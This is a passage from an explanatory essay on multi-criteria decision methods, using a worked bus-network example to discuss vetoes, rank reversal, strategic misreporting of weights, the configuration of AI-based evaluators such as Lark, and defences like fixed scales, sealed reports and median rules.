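Defenders would say that an additive total contains the same judgement but hides it. Munda accepts that policy-makers may overrule a compromise, provided they do so openly and take responsibility. But openness helps the residents only if they can hold the authority to account. The authority could protect them better by announcing a tie-break in advance, such as choosing the shortlisted plan with the higher score from its least satisfied group. That rule would select C, by 57 to 15.

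### Who gains from a veto

The British manual prefers additive scoring for most public decisions because it is more transparent and leaves a clearer audit trail. But the manual acknowledges that outranking reflects a political reality, since a plan that does very badly on one criterion may provoke intense lobbying from the people it harms. This argument applies to groups that can lobby. Residents without cars may need a formal veto to stop a plan that a business association can stop by lobbying.

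But a uniform veto can hurt the residents it is meant to protect. The 80-point rule applies to cost and air quality as well as access, and Plan B is 100 points worse than the best plan on both. B is the residents' favourite, but it would no longer outrank A or C even with their own weights. A veto limited to access would avoid this, but the authority would have to explain why losing the only way to reach work is a more serious harm than a large bill. It could argue that the city can spread a bill over many taxpayers and many years.

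Strict vetoes can also leave the authority without a preferred plan. If a deficit of 45 points were enough for a veto, none of the bus plans would outrank another. If groups could reject whole plans and the authority raised the earlier limit from 20 points to 60, the budget office and the residents could both reject C, leaving no plan.

The city would then keep its old network. If the current buses are cheap and serve few people, the budget office could block every improvement without losing anything. Haymond raises the same problem in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, which looks at countries where rival groups share power after a conflict. A veto can protect a minority's vital interests and help it trust its partners, but it can also be used to obstruct the government.

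The authority could reduce this danger by limiting the veto to specified severe losses, such as the loss of a household's only route to work or a clinic, and by measuring each loss against the current network as well as the other plans. It should also apply the veto test to the current network. If the old buses already leave people unable to reach a clinic, blocking every new plan would not protect them.

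## When an added plan changes the winner

The calculations so far have compared the same three plans, but an AI system can write a fourth in seconds. Adding it can change which of the other three wins, even if the new plan loses. This is rank reversal, a change in the order of two plans caused by adding or removing another. If Plan C lost to Plan A because somebody proposed an unpopular fourth plan, a resident could fairly ask why that plan affected the result.

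### Belton and Gear's copy

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the best-known example in 1983, as an objection to AHP, which scores options in the same way as it weights criteria, by turning pairwise comparisons into shares that sum to 1. The example has three options, unrelated to the bus plans, and three equally weighted criteria. Peng, Liu and Wu reproduce the scores:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
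|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Option B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

The columns add up to 11, 11 and 18. Option A's total is (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) / 3 = 0.45, and Option B's is (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) / 3 = 0.47, so B wins.

Adding an exact copy of B makes the column totals 20, 12 and 27. A now wins with 0.37, while B and its copy get 0.29 each, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

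The reversal comes from dividing by the new sums. B is 8 points ahead of A on the first criterion, 8 behind on the second and 1 ahead on the third. Before the copy is added, the analyst divides both eights by 11, so they cancel out, and B wins because of its extra point on the third criterion. The copy is strong where B is strong, so it raises the first sum much more than the second. B's lead on the first criterion is then worth 8/20, or 0.40, and its deficit on the second is 8/12, or 0.67.

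Defenders of AHP objected that an exact copy is not a real option. James Dyer, a decision theorist, therefore used a near-copy with scores of 8, 1 and 8, and A still won by 0.37 to 0.30. Adding an option that does not resemble the leader can also change the ranking. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, starts with two options that tie at 0.50 each. After he adds an option that the second dominates, the first leads by 0.38 to 0.35.

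### Plan D

With additive scoring on a scale from 0 to 100, adding a copy of a plan doesn't change how the existing plans rank, because the best and worst plans on each criterion stay the same. Adding a plan that is better or worse than all the others on some criterion can still reverse their order.

Suppose the AI system proposes a Plan D that runs small buses down almost every street. It matches Plan B on cost and air pollution, but would score 160 for access on the old scale. To keep the top of every scale at 100, an analyst rescales access, so D gets 100, B drops from 100 to 62.5, and C drops from 55 to 34.4. The table shows the totals under the groups' average weights.

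| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D | 53.3 | 36.7 | 59.7 | |
| Access rescaled, weights kept | 53.3 | 22.9 | 52.1 | 36.7 |
| Access rescaled, weights adjusted | 43.7 | 30.1 | 48.9 | 48.1 |

With the old weights, A overtakes C, and D is far behind both. But the groups set those weights before D was added, when the average of 0.367 for access was the value of moving from Plan A's level to Plan B's. The swing now extends to Plan D's level and is 1.6 times as long as before, so the weight should rise to 0.587 before the analyst rescales the weights to sum to 1. With the new weights, C leads, just ahead of D.

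C overtakes A once the groups make about a sixth of the full correction. By Fischer's figures, they would easily do that with swing weighting, but with direct importance ratings they would correct too little and A would stay ahead.

The last step goes wrong if the analyst divides each group's adjusted weights by their own total, so that each set sums to 1. C then gets 50.0 points, A 47.9 and D only 43.4. The residents' adjusted weights add up to 1.48, against 1.06 for the budget office, so this division shrinks the residents' points most. They lose influence just when a plan that suits them has been added. Dividing every group's weights by the same number avoids this.

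The same repair works for AHP. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) gives an example in which one option leads another by 0.523 to 0.477 until a third is added and the order flips. The paper corrects this by keeping the old unit of measurement, by adjusting the criterion weights, or by tying each weight to a particular option that stays on the list. All three corrections restore the original ratio of 1.096 between the two old options and put the new option first by a wide margin, although ordinary AHP had wrongly ranked it second.

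### Flaw or legitimate change

Belton and Gear treated rank reversal as a shortcoming of AHP. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, went further and called AHP's rankings arbitrary. He blamed the assumption that people can weight the criteria without considering the levels below them in the hierarchy. He proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, which ties each criterion's weight to the range of outcomes on that criterion.

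Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that a new option can rightly change what the others are worth. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty retells a story about a woman choosing between two hats who slightly prefers hat A. When the shop assistant finds a second hat A, the woman buys hat B because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat as her. With Saaty's weights of 0.4 for style and 0.6 for rareness, hat A wins by 0.6 to 0.4 before the copy is found, and hat B wins by about 0.51 to 0.25 afterwards.

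Her choice is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Belton and Gear, because she has changed a judgement about the original hats. In their example, every judgement about the original options stays the same. In Saaty's numbers, the two hats start out equally rare, and B becomes six times as rare as A when the copy appears. If she still thought A and B equally rare, A would stay ahead by 0.37 to 0.26.

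Another of Saaty's examples does keep the judgements fixed. Product A is five times as good as product B but three times as expensive, and it wins by 0.54 to 0.46 when quality and price count equally. When he adds product C, which is as good as A but costs twice as much as A, B beats A by 0.38 to 0.34. Saaty explains that C makes A look overpriced. Yet he also mentions a familiar sales trick, in which a shop puts a $1,000 product beside a similar $300 one so that customers who preferred a $150 product switch to the $300 one. The added product is the most expensive in both cases, but it makes the middle-priced product more attractive to the shop's customers while lowering its rank in AHP. AHP's reversals are therefore not a dependable model of how people react to new options.

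The defenders' better argument is that scarcity can make an option more valuable. In an example Saaty takes from Ernest Forman, a company values Jack above Susan because only he has computer skills. When it hires John, who also has them, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. That makes sense for a company that employs all three. Schoner replies that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion, so that people can judge it directly. Scarcity does not matter for the bus plans, because the authority will run only one network, and adding copies of Plan C to the list does not make its buses more plentiful.

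The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty accepts that the order of independent options must stay the same unless a change in the list also changes the criteria and judgements. They disagree about when options count as independent. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) argue that copies are not independent, because filling the universe with copies of something would lower its value.

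*Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) offers a practical test of whether a reversal is justified. In its example, a diner in a strange city picks salmon over steak because he doubts the cook. The waiter then tells him that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The diner hates both, but he takes them as the sign of a good kitchen and switches to steak. This reversal is justified because he has learned something about the steak. Zalkind would call a reversal unjustified if people had the chance to revise their judgements, changed none of them, and the method still reversed the order.

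A useful check from Schoner is to withdraw the new option. If the kitchen sold its last frogs' legs, the diner would still want steak, because he would still trust the cook. In the bus example, withdrawing D puts C back ahead of A, so the scale caused that reversal.

Adding Plan D could still justifiably change the winner. Residents who see how good access could be might decide that the access Plan C offers is not worth having, and the authority should let them revise their scores or weights. For choosing a single plan, the critics are right about the arithmetic, but the defenders are also right that any method should let people change their minds.

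In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) rejects Belton and Gear's evidence for a different reason. He argues that AHP's figures are only estimates, so an example that treats them as exact proves nothing. He shows that rounding true priorities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 to AHP's scale can produce perfectly consistent answers and a three-way tie for first place. This is a good reason to distrust a lead as small as B's 0.02 over A. However, imprecision doesn't explain why adding a copy of B favours A, which happens because the copy changes the sums.

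### What the ideal mode leaves open

AHP's defenders later added an ideal mode, in which the analyst divides each column by its best score instead of its sum. In Belton and Gear's example, the best score on every criterion is 9 with or without the copy, so B beats A by 0.70 to 0.67 in both cases. Belton and Gear had proposed this way of normalising in 1983, and Saaty and Vargas had answered with an example in which it also reversed the ranking.

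Adding a plan can change the winner when the new plan sets a new best score. Plan D does this, and A overtakes C. Dividing by the best score gives the same result as rescaling from 0 to 100, because the worst access score in the table is zero.

Saaty and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best scores once, for the first set of options, and letting later options score above 1. D would then score 1.6 on access, and C would stay ahead of A. But the result would depend on which plans came first. If D had been on the original list and the analyst had used the same weights, A would have led C from the start. Keeping the original scale works only if the groups chose their weights for that scale.

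Changes to the criteria can also reverse the order. Wedley and Wijnmalen discuss a case in which two options tie on a criterion that carries 60 per cent of the weight under its heading. If the analyst drops that criterion and spreads its weight over the others under the same heading, the option that trailed by 0.477 to 0.523 leads by 0.51 to 0.49. The ideal mode does not prevent this reversal. With the same figures, that option trails by 0.79 to 0.84 before the change and leads by 0.74 to 0.72 after it. Wedley and Wijnmalen see no advantage in dropping such a criterion.

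The ideal mode also doesn't help when people's pairwise answers contradict each other. A new option adds comparisons, and if these are inconsistent with the old ones, they can change the order of the old options even on a single criterion.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids the problem of changing scales. The analyst raises each score to the power of its criterion weight and multiplies the results, so dividing a column by a different number changes every option's total by the same factor. Zhü, Cooper and Yáng (2014) show in *Resolving Rank Reversal in Consistent and Independent AHP Models* that the ratios between the old options then stay the same if the judgements are consistent and the elements are independent. But the rule needs scores with a true zero. It would give bus plans A and B totals of zero just because each is the worst of three on some criterion.

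### How often it happens

Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella, in *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, estimated how common reversals are. In each of 100,000 trials, they generated random scores from 1 to 9 for four options on five criteria, ranked the options, removed one and checked whether the other three stayed in order. When the criteria had equal weights, the order changed in about 23 per cent of cases. Reversals became rarer as the weight concentrated on fewer criteria, and they cannot happen when one criterion has all the weight.

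The researchers also tried different ways of combining the criteria. The closer the rule came to multiplication, the fewer reversals they found.

They then simulated groups of five people and merged their judgements with the geometric mean. Reversals occurred about half as often as for one person, and were also less common in groups of other sizes. One likely reason is that averaging random judgements makes extreme scores rarer, so removing an option shifts the scales more evenly. Fedrizzi and colleagues suggest that rank reversal becomes less common as consensus increases, but their simulated people gave independent random answers. Real groups have shared interests, and this kind of averaging would not help three groups that accept one table of scores but disagree about weights, as in the bus example.

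The 23 per cent includes any change in the order of the remaining options, even below first place. It is also based on options drawn at random, so it is a poor guide to lists that somebody has written to get a particular result.

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) describes a related case in which the ranking changes without a new option. Astronauts testing designs for NASA's planned Gateway station compared 20 features of a habitat in pairs. For each pair, they recorded only which feature mattered more, or that the two tied, and NASA's manual turned "more important" into the number 2. Mazurek and Calvo took the first six features and tried other numbers, keeping the astronauts' answers the same. With 2 or 3, trash removal ranked third and a table fourth. With 4 or more, the table ranked third. The answers passed AHP's usual consistency check.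 Deriving the weights from the geometric mean of each row of the comparison matrix avoids this reversal, and gave the two features equal weight whichever number was used.

The paper presented the effect as new, but in a longer study, *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, Calvo and Mazurek (2026) acknowledge that others had described it since 1993. They also show that it can change the winner: in one example with five options, replacing 2 with 9 moves first place from the fifth option to the first. In their simulations, the instability became more frequent as the number of options grew, so a long list of plans from an AI system makes it more likely.

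### ELECTRE, PROMETHEE and TOPSIS

Methods that compare plans two at a time can also produce reversals, because the analyst must then combine the comparisons. TOPSIS, another common method, ranks plans by how near they are to an imaginary plan with the best score on every criterion and how far from one with the worst. It divides each criterion's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding copies of a plan changes the scales, as it does in AHP. The table applies all three methods to the bus plans with the average weights.

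| Method | Result for A, B and C | Added plan | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRE I | shortlist of A and C | cost 100, access 10, air quality 100 | shortlist of B and the new plan |
| PROMETHEE II | C 0.20, A 0.07 | A, but one point worse on cost and air quality | A 0.26, C 0.18 |
| TOPSIS | A 0.55, C 0.54 | exact copy of A | C 0.56, A 0.48 |

The ELECTRE result uses the earlier concordance threshold of 0.6 and the 80-point veto. The new plan outranks A and C, which removes both from the shortlist. It can't outrank B, because it is 90 points worse on access. B had been off the shortlist only because C outranked it, so B returns once C is removed, although C still outranks B in a direct comparison.

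In PROMETHEE, Plan A beats its inferior copy on two criteria and loses to it on none, which raises A's average. The Borda count has the same weakness. Adding two slightly worse copies of Plan C would give C 9 points and A 8, reversing A's win. Near-copies therefore help the original under these two rules but hurt it under TOPSIS and ordinary AHP.

### When an AI system writes the list

In the past, a fourth bus plan might have taken engineers months, which limited how many an authority could consider. An AI system can add fifty in an afternoon, and small differences in its instructions change the kind of plans it produces. If an official asks for variations on the cheapest network, the system will fill the list with near-copies of Plan A, whereas a request for the widest possible range will produce extremes such as Plan D. The official could write either prompt without meaning to favour anyone.

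An official could also add a plan on purpose to change the winner, and the most effective way to do so may look generous. Suppose the analyst rescales access and keeps the old weights. A budget office that wanted Plan A could then ask the AI system for the most lavish bus service it can design. Any plan that costs as much as B, is no cleaner than B and scores above about 146 on access puts A ahead of C. The lavish plan itself cannot win, because its total stays at 36.7 however good its access is.

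The residents could respond by proposing an absurdly expensive plan. If it exceeded Plan A's cost by twice as much as Plan B does, and was no better than the worst existing plan on anything else, rescaling would shrink the cost differences between the serious plans. C would lead with 71.6 points, and B would overtake A by 58.3 to 53.3. Dropping dominated plans before setting the scales would stop this trick but not the budget office's, because no plan dominates D.

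Near-copies are hard to remove because options with the same scores can still be different. Schoner imagines choosing a summer activity for enjoyment and exercise. He prefers tennis to golf, then discovers hiking and rates it exactly like tennis. AHP may then rank golf first, even though he prefers both tennis and hiking. Deleting hiking as a duplicate would be wrong, since it is a different activity. Two bus plans could likewise have the same scores but serve different streets, so an authority that merges them automatically may remove the one that some residents need.

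Leaving a plan out has more influence on the result than adding one. If the AI system had never proposed Plan C, Plan A would have beaten Plan B by 63.3 to 36.7 after rescaling, and nobody could have told from the table that a compromise was missing. Choosing a different scale would not have corrected for the omission.

### Stopping the list from deciding

The simplest protection is to fix the scales before asking for plans, using realistic end points of the kind Monat recommends, and to have the groups give their weights for those ranges. A plan outside the range would then score above 100 or below 0 without changing the scale. On the original scale, C beats D by 59.7 to 58.7 and A is third.

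That result is close, since D would win if it scored 163 on access instead of 160. The authority should go back to the groups and ask what the extra access is worth to them, because they gave their original answers before anyone had imagined so much of it.

If the authority sets its scales from the plans, it should ask for weights again whenever a new plan changes a range. Generating every plan before the weighting interviews, as the Bochum researchers did, avoids repeated questions. But a single odd plan among hundreds can widen a range well beyond anything the groups would seriously consider, so an analyst should check which plans set the end points.

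Before announcing a winner, the authority can also test the list of plans. It adds an exact copy and a slightly worse copy of each leading plan, then removes the losing plans one at a time, repeating the whole calculation after each change. The original three plans pass under additive scoring. Adding copies doesn't change their order, and C still wins without B, by 56.7 to 43.3, or without A, by 63.3 to 36.7, even if the analyst rescales everything and keeps the old weights. The list with D and a rescaled access column fails, because removing D changes the winner from A to C. The authority should then ask the groups whether learning about D changed their judgements. If not, the authority should correct the scale or the weights.

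Tests like these cannot find a plan that nobody proposed. The authority should keep the prompts and a record of every plan that it or the AI system discarded, and each group should be able to request plans of its own. Such requests are much safer with fixed scales, because under additive scoring a losing plan then has no effect on the order of the others.

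## When weights are reported or set strategically

So far, every group has reported its weights honestly. Suppose the budget office knows that Plan C is ahead and claims to care only about cost, reporting weights of 1, 0 and 0 instead of its true 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Plan A's average across the three groups rises from 53.3 to 60, Plan C's falls from 59.7 to 55.7, and Plan A wins. By each group's true weights, the budget office gains 23 points from the lie and the residents without cars lose 43.5.

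A smaller lie would also work. If the budget office keeps its weights on access and air quality in the same proportion to each other, it only has to raise its reported cost weight to 0.88.

### Why averaging rewards extreme reports

For any group, A's lead over C is

55 × cost weight − 55 × access weight − 50 × air quality weight

The budget office's true weights give A a lead of 23 points. Each 0.1 of weight that the office moves to cost adds 11 points to that lead if it comes from access and 10.5 if it comes from air quality. The lead is therefore largest, at 55 points, when the office puts all its weight on cost. The office's weights must give A a lead of more than 42 points to put A ahead on the average.

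The best lie depends on which plans are competing. If they were B and C, the budget office would want C to win, and would do best to claim that it cared only about air quality, where C is 100 points ahead of B.

Groups with strong honest views have less room to exaggerate. The residents' true weights already put C 43.5 points ahead of A, and the largest lead they can report is 55 points. If they respond to the budget office by putting all their weight on access, A still wins, 55 to 54.5.

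If all three groups put all their weight on their most important criterion, the average weights become 0.67 for cost, 0.33 for access and zero for air quality, even though every group cares about air quality. A then wins by 66.7 to 48.3.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards lying. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule either has a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or is open to manipulation, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

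The theorem applies directly only to rankings, but Gibbard also proved a broader result for any procedure without chance, including those that use weights or scores. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some participant has no report that is best whatever the others do. An authority therefore can't avoid the problem by asking for weights instead of rankings. Asking for pairwise comparisons doesn't avoid it either, since Vaish, Misra and colleagues show that any voting rule based on them can be manipulated in principle, as long as every option can win.

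These results don't show how often lying helps a group. In a majority vote on the bus plans, two of the three groups rank A first, so the residents cannot change the result with any ranking. There are also exceptions to the results, since no group has a reason to lie in a majority vote between only two plans or when a randomly chosen group decides alone.

Another exception is a choice on a single scale, such as a fare, where everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. If the authority adopts the median ideal, nobody gains by misstating theirs. Honest reporting is harder to ensure with criterion weights because there are several of them and the groups care about which plan wins.

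The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also doesn't predict what happens when several people can manipulate at once, as *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) points out. The theorem shows only that each manipulator would gain by lying if all the others stayed truthful, but the same lie can backfire when others lie too.

### Lying without knowing what others will say

The budget office could be sure its extreme report would help only if it knew that C was the plan to beat. A milder lie doesn't require that knowledge. Suppose the office moves its 0.1 from access to cost and reports 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

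| Budget office's reported lead | True weights | 0.8, 0, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 23 | 34 |
| A over B | 70 | 90 |
| C over B | 47 | 56 |

The budget office actually prefers A to C and C to B, and therefore A to B. The false report makes all three preferences look stronger, so under averaging the report can only help the office, whatever the other groups report.

Sasaki (2023), in *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons*, models a group decision as a game in which each person chooses which pairwise preferences to submit and cares about the outcome. He finds that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do, only in very limited situations. Honesty is often weakly dominated, meaning some other report never does worse and sometimes does better. To choose such a report, a person needs to know how the analyst will combine the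 answers, but not what the others will answer.

AHP's scale, which limits answers to between 1/9 and 9, happens to keep Plan C ahead. Suppose the groups answer pairwise questions and the analyst merges the answers with the geometric mean. If the other groups are honest, the budget office's most effective answers still leave C ahead by 61.4 to 60.7, and those answers would also fail the consistency check. But if the analyst instead takes the geometric mean of weights that may be zero, the budget office can remove access and air quality from the evaluation by reporting weights of 1, 0 and 0.

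### Forging a consistent set of comparisons

The consistency check is a poor defence against a manipulator with software. Strada and Kułakowski (2022), in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, consider an expert who takes bribes to rank one option above another. The briber pays a fixed amount for each comparison the expert changes, so the aim is to change as few as possible while keeping the consistency index at or below 0.1.

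One of their algorithms changes answers in the promoted option's row of the comparison matrix, starting with its comparison against the rival. It sets each changed answer to a fixed multiple of the rival's answer in the same column. The other algorithm computes a perfectly consistent matrix in which the promoted option wins, then copies answers from it into the real matrix, starting with those that differ most, until the order changes.

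In the worked example with four options, the promoted option starts last with 6 per cent of the total priority, while its rival leads with 42 per cent. The row algorithm changes three of the six comparisons and puts the promoted option first with 39 per cent. The consistency index falls from 0.14 to 0.05, so the forged answers appear more consistent than the honest ones.

In simulations, the second algorithm almost always succeeded when the original answers were not too inconsistent. Both algorithms assume that the manipulator knows the full honest matrix in advance and has time to calculate. Strada and Kułakowski therefore suggest keeping outsiders away from experts while they answer, and giving the experts neither too much nor too little time. This advice suits a panel of engineers better than a group of residents, who may need to discuss the questions.

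An analyst can detect the row algorithm by looking for two rows in which several answers have the same ratio. The other algorithm leaves no such obvious pattern. Strada, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method*, trained neural networks to recognise three simple kinds of manipulation. *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method* (2024) proposes an index of how hard a ranking is to manipulate, which an authority could use to decide when to look more closely.

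### The analyst who has seen the scores

An analyst who sets the weights has more power than any one group. In *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, Dong, Liu and colleagues study a single decision maker who knows every option's scores and may choose any weights. They calculate the best and worst rank each option can get as the weights vary, then look for the smallest change from the honest weights that achieves a desired ranking.

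One test of setting weights strategically covered 50 universities from the Academic Ranking of World Universities, which uses six measures, such as prizes won by staff and papers published. Changing the weights could place one university anywhere from 1st to 47th. The strongest university, which had the top score on five of the six measures, could fall only to 2nd. No weights could move the universities ranked 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th into 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th place.

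Depending on the weights, bus plans A and B can each come first or last, but C can never come last. Starting from the groups' average weights, an analyst who wanted A to come first would have to move only 0.06 from access to cost. One who wanted B to come first would have to move 0.16 from air quality to access. The first change is smaller than the difference between the weights that some elicitation methods give for the business association, so the analyst could make it just by choosing a method that favors A.

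Imprecise weights give the analyst even more freedom. *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) studies groups whose members state their weights as ranges, where getting them to revise those weights has a cost. If each group in the bus example gave a range of 0.06 either side of its true weights, the analyst could make A win by picking values within those ranges, without anyone having misreported their weights.

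Dong and colleagues recommend ordered weighted averaging as a defence. It gives one weight to an option's best score, another to its second best, and so on, whichever criteria the scores come from. With this method, the university that could rank anywhere from 1st to 47th could rank only between 1st and 10th. The method also narrowed the ranges on average in simulations with random scores.

This protection has a serious drawback, which is that residents can't say that access matters more to them than cost. Ordered from highest to lowest, Plan C's scores are 100, 55 and 45, while A's are 100, 50 and 0, and B's are 100, 0 and 0. C therefore wins under any weights except those that count only the best score, which produce a tie. An analyst can't manipulate that result, largely because the method leaves out how much each criterion matters, which is what the groups disagree about.

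### Lark and the party that configures the evaluator

When an AI system evaluates the plans, whoever configures it can act as the analyst. The configuration can contain explicit weights for the stakeholders, in addition to the priorities the model acquires in training.

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system in which language models write plans, improve them and play the stakeholders who rank them. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, multiplying each stakeholder's points by an influence weight. Tanugula and colleagues state that this method is robust to strategic manipulation, citing only a book by Duncan Black on the theory of committees and elections.

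The Borda count is easy to manipulate, because a voter can hurt a strong rival to their favorite option by ranking it last. Borda reportedly said that his method was meant only for honest people. Adding influence weights doesn't make the method harder to manipulate. In the following table, the residents have an influence weight of 0.4 and each of the other groups has 0.3.

| Reports | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
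|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups honest | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Residents put C first instead of B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |
| Residents put C first, the other two groups put C last | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Residents honest, the other two groups put C last | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |

The residents gain by ranking their second choice first whenever their influence weight is between one third and one half. The budget office and the association can defeat this move by ranking C last. But if they do so when the residents rank honestly, they end up with B, the plan both of them like least.

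Lark adds a further weakness by duplicating successful plans and adapting the copies, since near-copies can help the original in a Borda count.

Tanugula and colleagues did not test whether Lark resists manipulation, since no stakeholder in their experiment tried to misreport its preferences. They compared 14 systems on 30 invented scenarios, with a language model judging the plans on qualities such as feasibility and clarity. Lark had the best average rank. A version that used simple averaging instead of the Borda count scored 2.4 points lower out of 50, which is some evidence that the Borda count helped Lark write better plans.

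The people who configure simulated stakeholders have interests, and so a reason to lie, even if the simulated stakeholders themselves have none. If the three groups report honest rankings, A wins when the residents' influence weight is below 0.5, and B wins when it is above. C can at best tie. Whoever sets that weight chooses between A and B, and Lark takes the influence weights as given.

Lark also reduces the score of any plan whose description exceeds a target length. Suppose the target is 400 tokens (the units in which language models process text) and the penalty setting is 0.5. A plan described in 600 tokens then loses a quarter of its points. If this happened to Plan A in the first row of the table, its score would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and C would win. An operator could present the length target as a way to save computing costs. The authority should therefore publish such settings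 along with the weights, and fix them before anyone sees the plans.

### Fixing the weights early and publishing them

If the groups have to report their weights before they see the plans, the budget office cannot know that C is the leading plan. It can still guess that some plan will be cheaper than the rest, so it has a reason to overstate the weight it gives to cost. Early reporting is a stronger defence against the analyst, who can no longer adjust the weights to suit the scores. For this to work, the authority also has to fix in advance the scales, the aggregation rule and the tie-breaking rule.

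The drawback is that the groups commit to their weights before they know what is possible. The authority would also have to state realistic best and worst levels for each criterion first. If groups want to revise their weights after seeing the plans, the authority could keep the first reports on record and ask for a reason for each change.

Publishing the reported weights can discourage lying, but the timing matters. *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making* (Brunelli) shows how someone who knows their own comparisons and the group's average can work out ranges for the others' answers.

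With three groups and simple averaging, a group needs even less information to plan a lie. Suppose the authority publishes the average weights after a trial round. The budget office can multiply them by three and subtract its own to get the other two groups' combined weights of 0.6 for cost, 1.0 for access and 0.4 for air quality. It doesn't know which group reported which weights, but it can calculate that together they put C ahead of A by 42 points, and therefore exactly how far to exaggerate its own weights.

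The authority should therefore collect sealed reports and publish them together after the deadline, with each group's reasons. A budget office that reported 1, 0 and 0 would be saying that it would accept the worst access and the dirtiest air to save any money at all. If it had recently paid extra for cleaner buses, the residents could point this out. Publication can expose individuals to pressure from employers or neighbours, so the authority should publish the residents' weights only for the group as a whole.

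### Reducing the influence of outliers

A formula could instead give less influence to reports that look suspicious. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ways to do this. One reduces an expert's weight the further their priorities are from the group's average, and the other reduces it if their answers are unusually inconsistent. The paper also tests a mixture of the two.

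Kułakowski and colleagues simulated 4,000 groups of 20 experts comparing five to seven options. A briber paid the leader's strongest supporters to change their answers so that the runner-up would win. The bribed experts then rated the runner-up 9 times as good as every other option and the leader only one ninth as good. Bribing one to three experts was usually enough. The simulated briber knows who the strongest supporters are, but the researchers expect a real one to know less and do worse.

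The table shows the results for groups whose answers were reasonably consistent.

| Method | Original winner restored after bribery | Ranking unchanged when everyone was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 89% | 92% |
| Inconsistency | 85% | 94% |
| Mixture | 88% | 95% |

These are good results for experts who are estimating the same thing. In the simulation, every honest expert started from the same true priorities and differed from the others only through random error, so there was no honest minority for the methods to penalise by mistake. Kułakowski and colleagues justify using distance by arguing that honest and professional experts should mostly agree, so outliers are probably dishonest or unprofessional. This may be true of engineers estimating repair costs, but people who disagree about what a bus network is for can honestly give very different weights.

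In the bus example, the residents' weights are the furthest from the average. The distance method, with the five-to-one ratio that Kułakowski and colleagues use in their own example, gives the association a group weight of 0.53, the budget office 0.36 and the residents only 0.11. Plan A then beats C by 66.6 to 61.4, although nobody has lied. If the budget office lies and raises its cost weight to 0.88, the residents are still the furthest from the average, so the method would reduce their influence more than the budget office's, even though they reported honestly.

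Measuring inconsistency instead would not reliably detect manipulation, since the forged answers in Strada and Kułakowski were more consistent than the honest ones. Residents answering pairwise questions for the first time could easily look more suspicious than a budget office using software to prepare its answers.

The authority could still decide whom to question by looking at how far each stakeholder's weights are from the average. It could ask the residents which journeys they would lose, and the budget office what it has paid for access and clean air in the past. Their answers would be better evidence of whether they reported their weights honestly than the distance from the average.

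### Taking the median

The median is less sensitive than the average to extreme reports. The three groups' honest reports have medians of 0.5 for cost, 0.2 for access and 0.2 for air quality. These add up to 0.9, so the analyst divides each by 0.9 to get weights of 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. Plan A then wins by 66.7 to 59.4, even though every group reported honestly.

The residents' strong preference no longer affects the result, because the median for access would be 0.2 whether they reported 0.2 or 0.8. They could not make C win with any report, honest or not, as long as the other two groups' reports stayed the same. Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest reports, has the same effect here, because with three groups only the median is left.

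The budget office could still gain by lying about its weights. If it reported 1, 0 and 0, the median for air quality would fall to 0.1, and A's lead over C would double from 7.2 points to 14.4.

In 2019, Rupert Freeman and colleagues developed a family of rules, called moving phantoms, that fix this last problem. One of these rules adds four artificial reports for each criterion, at 0, t, 2t and 3t, and takes the median of all seven numbers. The value of t is set so that the medians add up to 1. With the groups' honest reports, t is 0.25 and the weights are 0.5 for cost and 0.25 for each of the others. A beats C by 62.5 to 61.3. If the budget office reports 1, 0 and 0, the weights stay the same.

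The rule guarantees that no group can bring the combined weights closer to its own by lying, where closeness is measured by the sum of the differences between the two sets of weights. But the groups want a good bus network, and combined weights closer to a group's own don't always lead to a better network for that group. If the residents reported 0 for cost, 0.6 for access and 0.4 for air quality, the combined weights would move slightly further from the residents' true weights. C would then beat A by 63.8 to 61.7, and the residents would be 43.5 points better off by their true weights.

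## Testing the result and justifying it to those affected

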